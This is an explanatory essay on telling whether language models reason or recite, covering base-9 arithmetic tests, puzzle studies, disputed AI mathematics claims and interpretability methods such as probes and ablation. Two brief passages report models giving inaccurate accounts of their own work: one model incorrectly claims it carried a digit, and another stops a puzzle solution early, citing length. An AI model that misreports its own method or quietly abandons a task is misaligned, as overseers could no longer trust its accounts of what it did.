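Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. When 36 and 47 are added in base 9, the units 6 and 7 make thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the units digit is 4 and 1 is carried. Then 3, 4 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 84. A model that repeats the familiar base-10 sum outputs 83.

Some sums have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, so they can't show which base a model is using. For example, 25 + 31 is 56 in both, because neither column adds up to nine or more. This is true of 1,260 of the 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9. A model that always gave the base-10 answer would therefore score about 24 per cent on a random selection, so a tester should leave these sums out.

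A pocket calculator set to ordinary arithmetic and the carrying adder described earlier would also answer 83, although neither looks up whole sums. Failure in base 9 therefore shows that a model's method is tied to base 10, but not that the model memorised its base-10 answers.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models, including GPT-4, on 11 kinds of task, with both the usual rule and a changed one. The changed tasks included adding in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, running programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. To check that a model had understood the new rule, the team also asked an easier question, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9.

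The models consistently did worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that performance depended partly on how often a base appeared in the training data. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

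Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a changed task can be harder in itself. To add 36 and 47 in base 9, for instance, a model might convert them to 33 and 43 in base 10, add them to get 76, and convert that back to 84. This method is general, but it has more steps where the model can make a mistake. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together, partly because accuracy under the usual and the changed rules tended to rise and fall together as they varied the difficulty.

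They also found that GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer, and they attribute this to memorisation. But there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 seems more likely to be using a well-practised method for base 10 than recalling stored answers.

These four models date from 2023, so their scores can't be used to judge current models. Tests of newer models have often used puzzles, which a tester can make harder without changing the rules.

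### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
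| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue pieces on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks to match a target | Depends on the target |

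The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Close to that point, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the prompt included the solution method, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

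Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning abilities did not generalise beyond a certain complexity. Many readers took the results to mean that the models can't reason at all.

That conclusion is an inference from performance to competence. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, use "competence" for an ability that someone has and "performance" for what they do on a particular occasion. A tired person who makes a mistake in long division can still divide. To judge whether the models had the competence to solve larger puzzles, we need to know why they failed.

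### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three objections within days. The reply was mostly written by the language model Claude Opus, as Lawsen disclosed. <br>

The first objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude could write. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before this limit, but argues that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

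Second, some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, and the original study counted every such attempt as a failure. Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that the models typically made their first wrong move early, at around move 40 of 255 in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. A model that stops to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list of moves, so saving space can't explain a wrong move. Models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs,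 which can be solved in 11 crossings.

The program is weak evidence of competence, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are in many programming textbooks and a model could have memorised one. The original experiment has the same problem. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, yet they suggest that models did worse at River Crossing because large examples of it are rare on the web. If so, familiarity also contributed to the models' success with the Tower of Hanoi.

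### What the reruns found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with 10 attempts at each size. The model still struggled at about eight disks, so answer length was not the whole explanation.

Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle was solvable. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, but did poorly with only four or five pairs when the boat held three. The larger puzzle is easier because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. Success at 100 pairs therefore doesn't show skill at planning, and the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues make a similar point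 about puzzles with few possible solutions.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that models fail at long puzzles because they make mistakes in carrying out a plan, not because they lack one. Small error rates add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

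H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. To measure execution alone, the team gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which words' numbers to look up and add to a running total. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one answer before its success rate fell below half, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the collapse. Five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255, so a model that solves five disks 95 per cent of the time would, at the same error rate per move, solve eight disks 66 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 255/31). The models in the Apple study were close to zero by eight or nine disks, so they must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles. Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but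 that reasoning models don't, so this effect doesn't obviously explain the increase.

They also infer that the models knew the plan, since the models followed it correctly for many moves. But the first 31 moves for eight disks are the five-disk solution with two pegs swapped, so a model that had memorised the smaller solution could start the larger one correctly without knowing how to finish it.

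Execution can be made reliable from outside the model. <br>

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate model call for each move of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with over a million moves. For each move, their system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

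p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each call is 99 per cent accurate, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34 per cent chance of getting through 20 disks without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99 per cent chance. The actual run had no errors. The whole system achieved this by dividing up the task and counting votes, and a single answer from the model would almost certainly have failed. But the result does show that a model can fail the full puzzle even when it is nearly perfect at each move.

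Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave newer models the solution method and tested them one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on every move. In Checkers Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. The moves that caused trouble mostly differed between models, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

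With voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping every time with 14 pieces of each colour, never with 15, and 96 per cent of the time with 16. A test that stopped at 15 would have wrongly suggested that 14 was the model's limit. When Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead at the difficult points, it succeeded every time with 15 and 80 per cent of the time with 17. The failures at 15 therefore came partly from how the researchers had divided up the task. Since the prompt contained the solution method, these results measure how well GPT-5.2 follows a method and give little evidence of whether it could have found that method itself.

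### Checking a good score against internal evidence

A shortcut can produce a high score, so some researchers want to check what happens inside the model as well. Habibi and colleagues trained two small models to turn English requests into database queries. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should become a query for the column "website" in the table "backup". The correct names appear in the schema, a description of the database. One model received the schema in training. The other never did, so it could learn only which names usually go with which words. It still got 93.5 per cent of the names right in held-out questions.

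The team then changed a word in the schema and checked whether this affected the model's preferred answer, and whether restoring part of the model's internal activity consistently reversed the effect. The model trained with the schema passed 76 of 100 checks, and the other model passed 59.

A model that had never learned to use a schema passed more than half of the internal checks, though Habibi and colleagues present this as a success for such checks. A pass therefore favours real use of the schema by a likelihood ratio of only 0.76 / 0.59, or about 1.3. Internal checks need a known false-positive rate, as tests for memorised text do. A stricter behavioural score distinguished the two models at least as well. The model trained with the schema got 94 per cent of complete queries exactly right, compared with 72 per cent for the other. When the researchers removed the schema, the score of the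 model trained with it fell to zero, which is much clearer evidence that it relied on the schema.

### What a drop in score shows

Suppose a model gets 95 per cent of base-10 sums right, and 60 per cent of base-9 sums whose answers differ from those in base 10. This result counts against two explanations. A model that only recited base-10 answers should score close to zero on the base-9 sums, and one that used a single method equally well in both bases should score about 95 per cent on them.

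The same average score can have different explanations. The model may work out some sums and recite others, or it may always work them out but make more mistakes when the carrying rule is unfamiliar. The wrong answers can help distinguish these possibilities. For 36 + 47 in base 9, an answer of 83 suggests that the model fell back on base 10, whereas 74 suggests that it used base 9 and forgot to carry. If most of the errors are base-10 answers, the first explanation becomes more likely, provided the model has shown that it understood the instructions.

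A drop in score measures how much a model depends on whatever the tester changed. The synonym experiment is good evidence that four small models depend on familiar wording, and the Apple study is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable on longer puzzles. Neither result shows that the models had no general method. If the score doesn't drop, that is evidence that the model doesn't depend on the feature the tester changed, but it may still depend on something that stayed the same.

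## Whether a model discovered a result or retrieved it

When a company announces that a language model has solved an open problem, somebody usually replies that the model copied the solution. The two sides are often arguing about different questions, which can have different answers: whether the result is correct, whether it is new to the world (nobody had published it), and whether it was new to the model or came from its training data, a web search or a user.

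| Case | Correct? | New to the world? | New to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model finds a proof in an old journal | Yes | No | No |
| A model proves a theorem whose only earlier proof is in an archive it never had access to | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model repeats a proof from a user's unpublished draft | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model makes up a faulty proof | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI now publishes some of its models' proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check shows that the proof is correct, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. It doesn't establish that the result is new, as Techno-Science pointed out in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, because a proof copied from an old journal would also pass. A literature search gives evidence about whether the result is new to the world, but finding out whether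 it was new to the model requires records of how the developer trained and used the model.

### The Erdős claims of October 2025

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on erdosproblems.com. In October 2025, a post on X described OpenAI's GPT-5 as dealing with problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, went further and announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

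Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

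The papers settled the dispute without anyone having to examine the model, because anyone could read them and see that the solutions were older than GPT-5.

Some critics overstated the case in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references, and Weil's post, not GPT-5, presented the solutions as new. Finding a published proof is also no evidence of whether the model could have produced one itself. The search was still useful, because relevant papers can be scattered and use different terms for the same thing.

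### New theorems with old parts

A result that is new as a whole but relies on existing ideas is harder to judge. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came from GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes complaints about two of the ten.

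One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. The mathematician Stephen Miller said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his. OpenAI had presented the argument as the model's own. The other result concerned algebraic structures called groups. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and Astra proved that at least one group is an exception. The proof's key step combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

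OpenAI first said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. Miller said the pattern pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

None of this shows that Astra copied the theorem about groups, since the two earlier papers did not contain it. Astra may have taken the key ideas from its training data or arrived at some of them independently, and the finished proof could look the same either way. Mathematicians have to cite earlier work in both cases. AGMAI, an independent group of nine unpaid mathematicians that advises AI companies, says so in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A missing citation is therefore a fault in scholarship but weak evidence about how the model found the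 idea.

Checking each step of a proof separately helps show whether the model discovered or retrieved it. Even if a critic can trace every lemma to an earlier paper, the model may have been the first to combine the lemmas, which mathematicians often count as a discovery when a person does it.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark published by the research organisation Epoch AI in September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid the difficulties of 2025 by choosing the questions in advance. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions he judged would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It has no internet access, but it can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

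A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, while the official run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon".

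One of the two problems in the official run, number 126, concerns sums of pairs. In the set {1, 2, 3}, for example, the pairs add up to 3, 4 and 5, and the primes that divide these sums are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for a set of n numbers, the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least in proportion to the square root of n. Astra solved the problem in all four attempts, using what appear to be three distinct arguments. A model that had memorised one proof would tend to repeat it, so the variety is some evidence against recitation, though Adamczewski and Bloom stress that they have examined the proofs only superficially.

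"Open" still means that nobody has noticed a solution, but for these problems it is much better evidence that none exists. To use invented figures, suppose 10 per cent of a large collection of problems have a forgotten published solution. If experts would have noticed such a solution half the time, an obscure problem still listed as open has about a 5 per cent chance of having one. If they would have noticed it 99 per cent of the time, as seems more likely for a famous problem, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, whereas most of the 68 have received a great deal of attention for decades.

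Epoch AI can also remove any problem that somebody solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All 17 solutions came after the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch AI had evaluated, which was June 2026.

Suppose a future model with a cutoff after those 17 solutions solves 20 of the 68 problems, including 15 of the 17. Its raw score is 29 per cent, but it solves only 5 of the other 51, or 10 per cent. The lower figure excludes recitation of the known solutions, but it may understate the model's ability, because the problems solved first were probably the easier ones. The rule works only if developers report their cutoffs accurately.

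The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but whose proofs they have never published or posted online, so the results should be new to the model. In the second round, four AI systems made 39 submissions, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. These problems are in one respect a better test for copying than open problems, because the contributors know where their proofs have been shared. But they can't show that a model can solve a problem that nobody else has solved.

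### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The revisions included correcting an outdated citation. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but was concerned about serious errors in the others.

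OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Choosing the successes from such a large set increases the concern that the model had already seen some of the solutions, because a model is more likely to solve problems whose answers it has seen.

Suppose 200 of the 4,000 problems, or 5 per cent, had a forgotten solution in the training data. If the model solved 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the other 3,800, it would have 180 retrieved results and 190 new ones. Almost half of its successes would be retrieved, even though 95 per cent of the problems were really open. If a literature search had first removed nine tenths of the 200, only 18 results, or about 9 per cent of the total, would be retrieved. It therefore isn't enough to say that nearly all the problems were open.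 These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened at OpenAI.

AGMAI had recommended in September that companies search the literature for ideas related to each proof. OpenAI said it followed the group's guidelines, and it set up procedures for revising papers and citations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. It also promised better citations in future releases. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at did a better job of citing others, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A correction procedure helps when a reader recognises an old result, but that could take years for an obscure problem. For each family, readers also need to know where OpenAI searched and what it found.

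OpenAI published the number of problems it had attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the model's name. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but without the prompts, nobody outside the company can tell whether any of them contained a useful hint. Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. AGMAI has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

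### A dispute about unpublished work

A literature search can't settle a claim that a model used unpublished work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof.

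The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The Lean proof doesn't show which account is true, because it would be valid under either.

A resemblance between the two pieces of work might not help much either, because two groups working on the same problem can easily reach the same idea. An unusual mistake or an arbitrary choice of notation that appeared in both would be much stronger evidence of a connection, because it is unlikely to arise twice independently. A long, arbitrary string can be traced to one file for the same reason.

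Dated records would be the most useful evidence. OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and The Next Web reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours. The instructions to those agents would show what people told them. Access logs would show whether anyone at the company had opened the mathematicians' material, and records of the training data would show whether it included any of that material. The mathematicians' dated drafts would show which ideas they had and when. An independent examiner could compare these records without publishing them.

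### What a claimant should publish

AGMAI asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. These requests are sensible, but a company that claims its model discovered something needs a few more records.

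| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Literature search, with the databases, search terms and date | Whether somebody had already published the result or its key steps |
| Training cutoff, including any later training | Which published solutions the model could have learned |
| Search of the training data for the proof and its main lemmas | Whether the model had seen them |
| Full log of web searches, files and other tools | What the model looked up while it worked |
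| All prompts, with earlier attempts and their results | Whether a person supplied a hint or selected a lucky success |
| Account of what people contributed | Who chose the problem, corrected errors and wrote the final text |

A summary of the model's reasoning can't replace the log, because the summary may omit a search and a model can describe its own method incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, incorrectly said that it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers. The log records what the model looked up but not what it remembered from training. Only the search of the training data addresses that, and usually only the developer can run it. The search should cover rewordings of the main lemmas as well as exact text, since a model could have learned an argument from a paper that states it in different notation.

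## What evidence from inside a model shows

Training records can show what a model might have remembered, but not how it produced an answer. To find that out, researchers can read the model's internal activity, remove part of it, or replace it with activity from another input. Each method supports a different kind of claim.

### Five claims about a part

Hu and colleagues separate several questions that people often treat as one, and say that a study may address only some of them, in any order. The estimating adder, which combines a rough total with the last digit of the sum, shows how these questions differ.

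| Claim | In the estimating adder, for 36 + 59 | Usual method | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Someone can read a 5 from the activity | Train a probe | Assuming that the machine uses it |
| The machine uses it | Changing the 5 to a 6 changes the answer from 95 to 96 | Swap in activity from another input | Crediting the new information with an effect that any disturbance would have |
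| The part matters | Without the last-digit part, the answer is only roughly right | Remove the part | Assuming that a part does nothing if its removal changes little |
| The part has a particular role | It adds the last digits instead of copying one of them | Interventions for which rival roles predict different results | Accepting the first role that fits |
| The parts are organised in a particular way | The two parts work side by side, and neither feeds the other | Disturb the parts separately and together | Treating a list of parts as an explanation |

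### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a piece of information from a model's activity. For example, a researcher might record a model's activity at each word of many sentences and train a probe to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity contains enough information to work out the answer. But the probe may have learned the parts of speech itself, rather than reading them from the activity. If the activity only identifies the word "cat", the probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun.

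Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for whether a probe is memorising its answers. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "cat" might have tag 17 wherever it occurred. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real linguistic tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model.

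| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the largest could memorise almost any labelling, so its success is the weakest evidence about ELMo. The control also affected a comparison between two of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

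*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, which uses random tags, is unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection is fair, because a high score on random tags shows that a probe can memorise, not that it did so on the real task. Testing the probe on words like "love", used both as nouns and as verbs, would help to settle whether it did.

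Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models encoded properties of language that their training task did not require. Similarly, researchers can read the category of an object someone is looking at from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

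### Removing a part

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by removing it, a method called ablation. They usually replace the part's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see how the model's answers change.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with three Pythia models. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They subtracted the model's score, or logit, for "John" from its score for "Mary". A difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". By the end of training, the 160-million-parameter model scored the correct name 3.79 higher on average, and a difference that size makes it about 44 times as probable as the other name.

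One attention head contributes to this lead by lowering the score of the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, the lead shrank by 2.66, but the model still preferred the correct name in 78 per cent of the sentences. In the billion-parameter model, removing the corresponding head reduced the lead by 1.59, and the model was still right 99 per cent of the time. Someone who counted only correct answers might have concluded that this head was unimportant.

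Removing a part can also understate its importance, because other parts can make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for missing attention heads. The size of this effect, called self-repair, varied with the input. For example, if one head adds 3 to the correct answer's lead, and a backup adds 2 only when that head is missing, removing the head lowers the lead by only 1.

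Removing both parts would reveal the backup. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on a region of the mouse brain that helps plan movements. When the researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

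An ablation can exaggerate a part's importance too. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silencing upsets other circuits that normally receive signals from the region.

### Swapping in activity from another input

An interchange intervention replaces some of a model's activity with activity from a different input. Dahiya and Blondin performed one on the sentence about Mary and John:

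1. They ran the model on a version in which Alice, not John, gives the drink, and recorded the activity at "Alice" in layers 3 to 5.
2. They ran the model on the original sentence and overwrote the activity at the second "John", in the same layers, with the recording.
3. They let the rest of the calculation run normally and compared the scores for "Mary" and "John".

They did this for many such sentences, both at the end of training and at an early point when the model tended to prefer the wrong name. They also replaced the activity with random numbers of the same overall size.

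| Activity at the second "John" | Average lead of the correct name, early in training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.75 | +3.79 |
| From the sentence with "Alice" | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random numbers | +0.17 | −0.34 |

In the last row, random numbers had almost the same effect as the new activity. The experiment therefore shows that the activity at the second "John" matters, and that it favours the wrong name early in training and the right one later. It doesn't show that the model read "Alice" from the new activity and stopped treating John as the repeated name, or that it used anything else specific to "Alice". Dahiya and Blondin draw the same conclusion.

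A narrower swap gave better evidence that the model uses a name's identity. Dahiya and Blondin had picked out a set of heads that seemed to favour the repeated name early in training. They changed only what these heads read at the first "John", replacing it with activity from a sentence that had a different name there, and left the second "John" alone. The heads' contribution moved away from "John" and towards the new name. We wouldn't expect general damage to favour that particular name, so the result supports the claim that these heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence.

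### A network that adds on circles

One of the most complete accounts of a mechanism describes a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

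They found that the network's score for a candidate answer c is approximately

score(c) = sum over k of α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), where w_k = 2πk/113

The sum has only five terms, for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and α_k is the weight of each. Each k, called a frequency, arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order. If c is the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five cosines equal 1. A wrong answer can do nearly as well on one circle, but it then does worse on others. For 100 + 20, with equal weights, the terms are:

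| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, the network could hardly tell 7 from 15.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network calculates the cosines in three steps. It first converts a and b into their sines and cosines at each frequency. Its attention and neurons then combine these, using the identities

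cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare the result with every candidate:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The researchers tested this account in several ways. The numbers that the network uses to represent its inputs had large components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, including the five in the formula. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Both findings could have been coincidences, so the researchers also changed the network. According to the formula, the output depends on ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

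| Change to the network | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas at a single frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| For comparison, give all 113 answers equal probability | 4.73 |

Keeping only the parts that are important under this account halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than guessing. The evidence thus shows that the pattern is present and that the output depends on it, and it identifies what most of the neurons contribute. The account is still approximate, since a single-frequency formula did not fit 79 neurons well. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network that performs just one simple task.

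### From memorising to generalising

The network learned its training pairs long before it could answer new ones, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues used two measurements to find out what happened in between. The restricted loss measures how well the network does using only the five frequencies in its scores. The excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs without those frequencies.

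For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network kept improving on the training pairs even without the five frequencies, so it was memorising answers. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary loss barely changed on training or new pairs. But its performance on the training pairs depended more and more on the five frequencies, which suggests that the general method was gradually replacing the memorised answers. The loss on new pairs dropped suddenly only after that, between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

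The researchers attribute this last phase to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters. Because the general method works with smaller parameters than memorising does, weight decay favours it and removes what remains of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the network did not switch from memorising to the general method.

For about 8,000 passes, ordinary test scores would therefore not have shown a major change in mechanism. However, the researchers could take these measurements only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network used. They say they still can't predict when such a transition will happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how such frequencies emerge from random starting values. It proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts that happen to start out well placed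 come to dominate during training.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Finding one network's method does not show that other networks use it for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. Both reached perfect accuracy and represented numbers as points on circles, but the team concluded that they used different algorithms.

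A 12-hour clock, on which 8 + 6 gives 2, illustrates the difference. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, adds the angles. The 8 is at 240° and the 6 is at 180°, so the total is 420°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60°, the position of the 2. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the 8 and the 6, which lies inside the circle in the direction of the 7. All the pairs that give 2, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 5, have their midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer.

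The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although 10 + 4 gives 2 and 9 + 3 gives 12. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

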